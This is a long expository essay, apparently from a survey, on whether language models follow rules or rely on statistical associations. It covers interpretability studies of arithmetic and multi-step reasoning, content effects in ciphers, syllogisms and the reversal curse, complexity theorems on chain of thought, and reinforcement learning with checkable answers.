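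Models trained on ordinary text have something similar to variable binding. Given "Ann lives in Rome and Ben lives in Oslo", a model has to connect each person to the right city. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that models from two families, Pythia and LLaMA, do this by adding a matching vector to both members of a pair, like putting the same coloured sticker on a coat and its ticket. According to Wu and colleagues, every sufficiently large model in the two families did this, and the vectors still worked when the researchers moved them from one task to another. We would expect this if the vectors mark only that two things belong together, whatever those things are.

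### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Tracing a whole computation is much harder in a commercial model, which runs many mechanisms at once. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the smaller models made by their employer, Anthropic. They identified features inside the model and mapped how, on particular questions, those features influenced one another and the answer.

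When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses parallel paths. One estimates the sum. Another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. The only number close to the estimate that ends in 5 is 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method that children learn in school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. It probably learned to add from examples of sums and to explain addition from people's explanations, and nothing in the training required the two to agree. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about whether it followed a rule.

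The path for the last digit is more general than a memory of "36 + 59 = 95", since it also helps with 126 + 49. It is less general than the rotation procedure, because knowing the last digit of 6 + 9 doesn't help with 7 + 8. But people also memorise the sums of single digits. The school method is a general rule because carrying lets someone who knows those sums add numbers of any length.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reached a more sceptical conclusion, that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". The researchers classified individual neurons by the kinds of results whose scores they raised. One neuron, for example, raised the scores of "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers labelled it with a pattern of digits and a range from 4 to 6. No such neuron can do a sum, but several can combine to produce the right answer. If one raises the scores of results between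 500 and 600, another those of results ending in 9, and a third those of results with a 5 in the middle, then 559 can get the highest score as the answer to 347 + 212.

Heuristics of this kind can combine to solve sums that a model has never seen, so using them doesn't mean the models were just remembering answers. But heuristics fail in a different way from a general procedure. Someone who knows how to carry can add two 30-digit numbers, given enough time and paper. A collection of heuristics, like the local rules in Othello-GPT, works only where it has enough of them to single out one answer.

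### Steps that the model does not write down

A question can also require a model to combine two facts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model first activated a representation of Texas, which they could manipulate, and then used it to get to "Austin", rather than relying on a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to the answer.

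The researchers could also change which operation the model applied to a word. Asked for the opposite of "small", the model answers "large". According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a report on the research, replacing the model's representation of "antonym" with that of "synonym" made it answer "little". The model therefore represented the operation separately from the word, as a classical program would.

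In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, reported larger-scale tests of unspoken steps, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They used these directions to read off which words the activations made more likely while the model was working on something else.

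In one test, researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but its direction was active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

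Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", so that exchanging the animals altered the answer directly, both exchanges should have worked at the same depth. The results for the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 also came in the right order, with 21 reaching the top of the list first, then 42 about eight layers later, and finally 49.

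These experiments show that a model can put facts together, but the facts themselves may still be associations, like the link from webs to spiders, which is of no use for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model's way of combining facts is general by exchanging "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. In this example, the same exchange changed all three answers correctly, as it should if the model has one procedure for looking up any country's capital and others for the language and the continent.

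Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked most often for countries and least often for number words. This is far less reliable than replacing a value in a classical program, which works every time. The method may have caused some of the failures, since it looks for one direction per token and a model might represent small numbers in some other way. The successes are therefore stronger evidence for a general procedure than the failures are against one.

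Other experiments showed that the model does not handle all information in this way. Given a passage in Spanish and asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language, Sonnet 4.5 named Gabriel García Márquez. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the network, it named Victor Hugo. But when they made the same replacement and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Something else in the network carried the information about which language to write in.

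The researchers then suppressed the ten most active of these directions at each position in the text. With the strongest version of this intervention, the model got almost none of the two-step questions right. It could still write fluently, classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Fluency alone is therefore weak evidence that a network can combine facts silently.

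### When knowledge overrides a rule

The premises "Everything with wheels is an animal" and "All bicycles have wheels" lead to the conclusion "All bicycles are animals", even though bicycles are vehicles. In 2025, Geonhee Kim and colleagues studied how language models handle such arguments, called syllogisms. According to Millière and Buckner, the team found evidence that the models form a circuit for syllogisms that does not depend on what the sentences are about. But knowledge of the world stored in other parts of the model could override this circuit, particularly when the conclusion conflicted with that knowledge.

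This can happen because, roughly speaking, each mechanism in a network adds to the scores of the tokens it promotes, and the network turns the totals into probabilities. Suppose that the syllogism circuit adds 3 to "animals" and that knowledge about bicycles adds 5 to "vehicles". If nothing else distinguishes the two words, "vehicles" will be e², or about 7, times as likely as "animals". With an argument about glorps and daxes, the circuit would add the same amount and determine the answer, because the model has no knowledge about glorps to outweigh it. The circuit works the same way in both cases, but only the second answer follows the rule. A test that varies the content would record this as a content effect, and the test scores alone would not show whether the model had a rule that was outweighed or no rule at all.

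A network can be statistical in its training and in the form of its output and still follow a rule when it computes that output. The network that adds modulo 113 learned from examples and outputs probabilities, but it computes each sum using trigonometry. Someone who argues that a language model cannot follow rules because everything in it comes from statistics therefore makes the same mistake as in the redescription fallacy.

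Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that this proves their point, since a network that learns to bind variables has become a classical system. Wu's network does use its activations as a kind of addressable memory. But it also copies the number from the first line and then corrects itself when that number is wrong, which a classical program looking up the value of z would not do. A symbolic description of the network leaves out this shortcut, which is part of what the network does.

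Their stronger reply is that they wanted to know why systematic thought is normal in human beings and not a lucky accident. Nothing in the design of a transformer guarantees that it will be systematic. Wu's network spent thousands of training steps copying numbers from the top of the program, and the small networks trained without weight decay never learned to add. What a network learns depends on its data, its training settings and sometimes its random starting weights. That is a good reason not to assume that a model follows a rule just because it is a transformer or has given some right answers, but it doesn't justify denying that a particular network follows a rule once researchers have found the circuit and shown that it works for any content.

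## Reasoning errors that follow the statistics of the training text

Researchers can rarely trace the circuit behind a commercial model's answer, but they can test the model's behaviour. They change a detail that should not matter without changing the problem's logic, such as the names in it, how often people write about that kind of problem, or whether the answer sounds plausible. A system that only applied the rule would do equally well on both versions. If accuracy changes, something besides the rule is affecting the answers, although the model may still have the rule, as with the syllogism circuit.

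The best-known experiments of this kind tested models from before 2025, so their scores are out of date. It matters more whether current models still show the same pattern of errors, and in several cases nobody seems to have checked.

### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 1, "coffee" becomes "dpggff". To decode a message, you move each letter back the same number of places. The method works as well for nonsense as for a sentence from a newspaper.

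In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would still do better when the decoded message was something people were likely to write. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They used another language model to replace some words with improbable ones of the same length, producing "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally, they shuffled all but the first and last words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

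GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly but 13% of the shuffled ones. It scored 97% at putting a reversed list of words back in order when the answer was a likely sentence, and 53% when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 could also spell 99.9% of 1,000 test words, so not knowing which letters its tokens contain does not explain the cipher errors. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the same researchers reported such effects in five models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3.

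They explain the prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(output) is how likely a text is to occur, whatever the input, and P(input | output) is how likely the coded message would be if that text were the answer. In a cipher, only one answer fits the coded message, so P(output) should make no difference. But a network's estimate of what fits is rarely exact, and if it leaves several candidates open, the more common text has an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's behaviour should look as if it calculated the two factors separately, not that it actually does so.

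*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports an example that fits this explanation. Given "udnler coptzh" and a shift of 3, GPT-4o explained the rule correctly and then answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be the meaningless "rakibo" rather than the English word "ranker". Suppose that the letters alone made "rakibo" 50 times as probable as "ranker", but that "ranker" was 1,000 times as common in text. Combining the two factors would make "ranker" 20 times as probable as "rakibo" (1,000 / 50).

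### Familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task

McCoy and colleagues also varied the size of the shift. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A shift of 3 is well known because Julius Caesar used it, and people on online forums use a shift of 13 to hide text such as spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with a shift of 1, 3 or 13 and fewer than 3% with any other. These were the three most common shifts in a large sample of web text, although GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3 than on 13, which was by far the most common. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample.

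GPT-4 might have learned a separate table of letter pairs for each common shift, such as D to A and E to B for a shift of 3. That table would decode any message with a shift of 3, even a shuffled one, but would not work for a shift of 2. Using such tables would be more general than memorizing particular messages but less general than applying the rule for shift ciphers. The scores are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it.

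The same thing happened with simple formulas. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied this approach to counterfactual tasks, which change an assumption that people normally take for granted. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. To add 27 and 35, you first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 1 + 2 + 3 makes 6, so the answer is 63. In base 10, it would be 62.

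The researchers also used bases 8, 11 and 16. Bases 8 and 16 are fairly common in text, while 9 and 11 are rare, so the comparison could show whether familiarity mattered. To check that a model understood the base, they tested whether it knew which number comes next. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the researchers gave 11 such tasks to GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. The models showed some ability to solve tasks in the abstract, but they often relied on narrow procedures that did not carry over to the changed version. No one seems to have published a repeat of these tests on reasoning models from 2025 or 2026.

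McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) later repeated the cipher tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. Both scores were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was still large. The model also used more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

The difference in o1's accuracy between common and rare versions of a task almost disappeared. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. But when the researchers made the tasks harder, some of the difference came back. When all the words began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. When the sentences were less likely, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift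 of 12.

This seems to be the latest direct replication, so it is unclear whether today's reasoning models still show the effect. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) provides some evidence about models released soon after o1. Adding a strategy for solving the task to the model's instructions improved the performance of weaker reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at its lowest setting, so these models still had room to improve at applying a rule that is the same for every message.

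### Facts learned in one direction

A model trained on the sentence "The inventor of the glass kettle is Nora Finch", with no other mention of Finch in its training text, may correctly answer "Who invented the glass kettle?" but fail on "What did Nora Finch invent?" Lukas Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. It affects facts stored in a model's weights. Models can usually answer both questions when the sentence is in the prompt, so they do not simply lack the ability to make the inference.

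Berglund's shorthand for the failure, learning "A is B" without learning "B is A", is imprecise because the reversed statement does not always follow from the original. A model that learns that whales are mammals should not infer that mammals are whales. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) avoids this problem by defining the test in terms of a relation and its inverse, such as "was invented by" and "invented".

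Next-token prediction may explain the failure. In the sentence about the kettle, training adjusts the weights so that "glass kettle" makes "Nora Finch" more probable. It does not require "Nora Finch" to make "glass kettle" more probable, because the kettle comes first. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. In that model's learned weight matrix, one block links the first item to the second and another links the second to the first. If the training text contains only the forward relation, the second block stays at zero.

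Researchers can reduce the failure by changing the training task, for example by training the model to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that this worked only if the training explicitly made the model predict the first item too. The model's internal representations also looked more like two entries, one for each direction, than like a single fact it could use either way. A model could therefore pass the reversal test by learning two associations.

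*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) suggests instead that a model represents Nora Finch differently when she is the subject of a sentence and when she is the thing to be predicted, so what it learns in one case does not transfer to the other. The paper introduces models that overcame the failure, but they relied on being told where the concepts were in each sentence. No one seems to have counted how often current reasoning models still make this kind of mistake.

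### School mathematics with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, so models may have seen them in training. To test for this, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of the problems into templates and making 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. For instance, "Ann picks 12 apples a day for 5 days and gives away 20" might become "Omar picks 17 apples a day for 6 days and gives away 35". Accuracy fell on the new versions across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning abilities.

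In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test with 20 of the models. They point out that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that cannot solve the original will probably fail most of the others. When they allowed each problem to have its own level of difficulty, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

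The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which models are more likely to get wrong. The researchers measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. The problem about Ann would score about 3.1 and the one about Omar about 3.6. Controlling for this score removed the significant effect in half of the remaining cases. The researchers also tried four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short program that did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant with any of these formats. The remaining problems differed between models. Some had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which thing, and others had trouble with arithmetic or with doing two tasks at once.

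This undermines Mirzadeh and colleagues' general conclusion, but it does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. A test with only 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of a few points. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant statements to some problems, but Długosz and colleagues did not examine that part of the study. Their models all came from the original list, so their results do not cover the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026.

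Rewording still affects more recent models. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested the latest models at the time on two sets of probability problems, one of textbook exercises and one of problems whose correct answers are counterintuitive. The models did markedly worse on one set than on the other, and their results also depended on the thinking setting. The paper reports clear evidence of what it calls token bias, meaning that models behaved differently when a problem resembled something in their training text than when it had the same structure but different wording.

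### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Consider this syllogism, which Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, use as an example:

1. All mammals walk.
2. Whales are mammals.
3. Therefore, whales walk.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid, because whales would have to walk if both premises were true. Its conclusion is false only because the first premise is false. By contrast, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but is invalid. The same form of argument would prove that mice are insects, since insects and mice both need oxygen.

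People tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones. Psychologists call this belief bias, and it is one kind of content effect. Another appears in the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be an adult and the cards show people's drinks and ages, although the logic is the same.

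Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave language models both kinds of problem, along with simpler inferences between sentences. According to Millière and Buckner's summary, the models were more accurate when the content agreed with the logic and made human-like errors when the two conflicted. They were also less confident on the problems that took people longer. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews later research that found content effects across various rules of propositional logic.

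Poddar and colleagues tested 14 newer models for belief bias, using 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 by hand and made variants of each, some with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". On average, the models were about 11 percentage points more accurate when validity agreed with believability than when the two conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and almost 47 for the worst.

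Their figures may overstate the bias of the weaker models. The researchers counted conclusions with invented words as unbelievable, although people have no prior beliefs about such conclusions. Their totals imply that the set contained 64 invalid arguments with "unbelievable" conclusions but only 20 with believable ones. A model that answered "incorrect" to everything would therefore score 78% where logic and belief agreed and 26% where they conflicted, a gap of 52 points, regardless of the arguments' content.

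Models do have biases of this sort. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on simple questions about what is probable and found that most favoured either "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Only 9 beat a minimum standard based on random answers. Results differed by up to 64 points between two wordings of the same negation.

A 2026 competition on syllogisms had a better design. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), one of the entries, its 960 arguments were evenly divided between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable. A model that always gave the same answer would show no content effect on such a set. The organisers scored each system as

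Score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

where CE is the size of the content effect and ln is the natural logarithm. A system keeps its full accuracy as its score only if the content of the arguments makes no difference.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to disregard how plausible the statements were and to reason step by step often still gave the answer that belief bias would predict. Together with the small gaps that Poddar and colleagues found in the best models, this suggests that belief bias has declined in some recent models but has not disappeared from all of them.

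### Explaining a rule without applying it

In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argued that a language model may explain a rule correctly but fail to apply it. They called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A model might, for example, correctly explain a rhyme scheme and then write a line that does not rhyme. Teachers usually assume that a student who can explain a rule can also apply it. An exam for people can use a few questions because people tend to misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. A model that misunderstands it in other ways may pass the exam without having the ability that the exam is meant to measure.

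GPT-4o's "ranker" is a small example, since the model stated the cipher's rule and then broke it. Explanations of shift ciphers are common in text, but the decoding of a particular meaningless string may never have appeared anywhere, so a model trained on text has had much more opportunity to learn the explanation.

De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, looked for a similar gap in debating. They collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. In most of them, the model followed formal rules for debate. Of the people who debated such a model, 11% said they had changed their minds, compared with 3% of those who debated ordinary ChatGPT. People who listened to audio versions reported changing their minds more often, 62% of the time when they did not know that an AI was involved and about 34% when they knew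 or had been warned.

The researchers then asked four other models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and five professional annotators to analyse the transcripts. Each had to judge, for instance, whether a speaker gave reasons for a claim and whether those reasons supported it. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.86 on the quality of arguments. Agreement between models and annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question. The models also gave inconsistent judgements. DeepSeek R1 gave the most points to the debater it named as winner in only 35% of debates, compared with 73% for people.

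De Wynter and Yuan conclude that models can debate persuasively without understanding the dialogue. Their evidence is less direct than that conclusion suggests, because the models that debated, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, were not the ones that analysed the transcripts. This prevented any model from judging its own arguments, but it also means they did not show that any single model could debate persuasively and fail to understand the dialogue. They also revised the annotators' instructions in response to comments after a practice round, so some of the disagreement may be about how to use the labels. The models' inconsistency is harder to explain in this way, because it was measured by comparing each model's judgements with one another.

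### The comparison with human error

Defenders of language models often reply that people make the same mistakes, and nobody concludes that people cannot reason. This is a good reply to anyone who takes belief bias as proof that a model has no rule. Millière and Buckner describe content effects in people as associations helping or interfering with a rule-governed process, and the syllogism circuit suggests that something similar can happen in a model. But similar errors do not show that the underlying processes are alike. A system that judged arguments only by their conclusions would also make errors where logic and belief conflict. Unlike a biased reasoner, it would get every such case wrong and do no better than chance on arguments about nonsense terms such as "blargs".

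The reply works less well for the ciphers, because someone who can decode a shift of 3 can also decode a shift of 2. McCoy and colleagues assumed this about people rather than testing it, though it is hard to doubt. People, too, would probably do better on likely sentences, since a person who loses her place while decoding may guess the next word from context.

Another objection is that these tests measure working memory instead of reasoning. GPT-4 had to decode whole sentences without writing out any steps, which few people could do in their heads. McCoy and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some versions of these tasks are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do them. A memory limit that affects both versions equally cannot by itself explain the difference. But it can when one version requires more work, as with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. Base 9 may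 likewise be harder than base 10 only because it requires an extra conversion.

Sceptics can accept all this and still say that the errors reveal what models are doing. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models generate text from learned associations and only appear to reason, because the people who wrote their training text were reasoning. This view predicts errors that follow the statistics of that text, but the successes are harder for it to explain. No association between words leads to "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", so when GPT-4 decoded a sentence like that, it must have used the letters of the code. At least for the shifts it knew, it had a procedure that worked on any message, even if it often made mistakes in applying it.

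The failure with a shift of 2 is better evidence that GPT-4 lacked the general rule. Its accuracy fell from 76% with a shift of 3 to 2% with a shift of 2. Neither memory nor the improbability of the answers explains this drop, because the memory load was about the same and the correct answers were the same 100 likely sentences. This is also where o1 improved most. It did about equally well on common and rare shifts when the answers were likely sentences, but its accuracy still fell by almost half when the answers were unlikely.

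## What writing out the steps adds to a model's reasoning

OpenAI trained o1 to write a chain of thought before it answers, and o1 handled rare ciphers far better than GPT-4 did. Floridi and colleagues think that such steps only look like reasoning. In their view, an instruction such as "let's think step by step" makes a model imitate how people set out their reasoning, which helps because text written that way tends to contain correct solutions. Alternatively, the steps might let a model carry out computations it could not do without them, and mathematical results support this for at least one kind of problem.

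### Why a single pass runs out of steps

A transformer sends its activations through every layer once to predict a token. A network with 60 layers can therefore carry out roughly 60 rounds of computation in sequence. A longer question gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel, but doesn't add layers. The fixed number of layers isn't a problem when the parts of a task are independent. For example, a network can check whether a page mentions coffee by comparing every word with "coffee" at the same time. But it becomes a limitation when each step needs the result of the previous one.

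Computer scientists describe this limit in terms of circuits, networks of simple components such as "and" and "or" gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if some gates can also check whether enough of their inputs are on. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs assume that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, but they hold for any weights, so better training would not remove the limit.

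Following five cups while someone repeatedly swaps two of them is probably not in TC⁰. It belongs to a class called NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper as the input gets longer. It is one of the hardest problems in that class, so a fixed-depth circuit for it would provide one for every other problem in NC¹. Most experts believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can follow the cups in a single pass for every possible number of swaps. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that tracking a chessboard is just as hard, by translating rearrangements of five objects into chess moves. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) extends the result to cups shuffled on video, which people follow easily by eye.

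Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to its next pass. A result that has reached the last layer can therefore go back to the first, and a chain of 100 tokens gives the model 100 passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what an idealised transformer gains from this. For an input of n tokens, a number of steps proportional to log n adds little, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists later results that place such transformers within TC⁰. With steps proportional to n, a transformer can follow the cups and simulate any other machine with a fixed number of states. If the number of steps can grow as fast as some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

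Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that extra steps never stop adding power:

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

Here CoT(r(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers can solve in about r(n) written steps, where r(n) is at least n, and ε is any positive number. The symbol ⊊ means that the set on the right contains everything in the set on the left and more. For example, there is a problem that a transformer can solve in about n^1.01 steps but no transformer can solve in about n. Unlike the result about the cups, this theorem doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

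When a problem needs more sequential steps than a model can do in one pass, the written tokens have to carry information from one step to the next. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) shows that meaningless filler tokens let a network do more work in parallel but not in sequence. Training a model to perform the steps silently doesn't remove this limit, because the model still answers in one pass. On these problems, therefore, a chain of thought cannot work merely by making the model write in a careful style.

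These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Models can also answer many questions without writing out steps. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), models without built-in reasoning scored between 68% and 95% on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC, when limited to 32 tokens of output.

### Following five cups

Suppose that five cups in a row hide a coin, a key, a ring, a bean and a die. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 3, and finally 1 and 4. With the positions written down, the work looks like this:

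| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | coin | key | ring | bean | die |
| Swap 1 and 3 | ring | key | coin | bean | die |
| Swap 3 and 4 | ring | key | bean | coin | die |
| Swap 2 and 3 | ring | bean | key | coin | die |
| Swap 1 and 4 | coin | bean | key | ring | die |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap, so no step gets harder as the game goes on. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) trains models on the task using chains of this kind, which record the full arrangement after every swap.

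A network that answers without writing out the steps can use fewer layers by combining swaps before it computes where anything is. Together, the first two swaps move the contents of place 1 to place 4, those of 4 to 3, and those of 3 to 1. The last two exchange the contents of 2 and 3, and those of 1 and 4. Combining these results shows that the coin goes from 1 to 4 and back to 1. Four swaps therefore take two rounds instead of four. Each further round doubles the number of swaps the network can handle, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000.

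Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found this method in transformers they had trained on rearrangements. Some of the networks also used a shortcut, first computing whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which takes a fixed number of layers and rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements. They then combined the swaps to choose among the rest. These networks sometimes did worse on long sequences. The researchers found no evidence that any network processed the swaps one at a time.

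Commercial language models can fail on tasks far too short to exhaust their layers. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B sequences in which each event rearranged five items. Without visible reasoning, the model got the final order right in only 3 of 100 two-event sequences, and it usually copied the latest event as its answer. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100 right. It also got every sequence of 8, 16 and 32 events right, but only one of four sequences of 256.

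The circuit theorems cannot explain the failures on two events, since combining two rearrangements takes only one round. Lee points out that a limit on arbitrarily long inputs does not establish the cause of errors on short ones. More likely, the model had learned from text how to carry out one step and write down the result, but had not learned to combine rearrangements without writing out the steps. Written steps can therefore remove a limit that no training could remove, and also let a model use a procedure that it has learned only in written form.

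Lee also tested ten models on documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five documents right by reasoning in writing, while four of the other models got none right. Sonnet wrote a median of 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. That is about 30 tokens per swap at every length, as expected if it worked through the swaps one by one. When Lee instead asked models only to list the swaps and had an ordinary program apply them, eight models got all five documents right, including the four that had previously got none. Those four could therefore read the swaps but had lost track of the positions. The other two models, which were much smaller at 4 billion weights each, got only three of the five documents right. The study is a preprint by one author at a company, with only five documents at each length,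 so its comparisons between models are rough.

### Training on answers that a program can check

A base model sometimes writes out useful steps, because its training text contains worked solutions. Reinforcement learning makes it do so more reliably. A common version of the method works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one. As *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
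3. The program compares each solution with the rest of its group by calculating its advantage:
   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)
   Here rᵢ is the reward of solution i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those in solutions with a negative advantage less probable.

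If two of eight solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven are right, each right solution gets only 0.38, so successes count for more when they are rare. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes how this leaves a model with no reward to learn from on the problems where it most needs a new way of reasoning.

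### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose that a base model solves a certain problem 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, is about 92%. Training that raises pass@1 to 80% makes the model much more useful to someone who asks once, but hardly more useful to someone who can ask 256 times and recognise the right answer.

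*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models caught up when both had many attempts. The range of problems a model could solve at all often shrank during training, because favoring its most successful approaches made it lose some that occasionally worked. The base models could already produce the chains of reasoning the trained models wrote. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions added new patterns of reasoning.

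The evidence has two weaknesses. Many of these problems have short numerical answers, so among hundreds of attempts a base model may get one right through faulty reasoning or luck. A base model also gives some probability to almost any text, so its ability to produce a solution means little unless it would do so in a realistic number of attempts.

The distinction between ability and reliability also becomes less useful as solutions get longer. Suppose a solution takes 200 steps, a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the solution. The model will succeed less than once in a billion attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will succeed about 13% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that were practically out of its reach.

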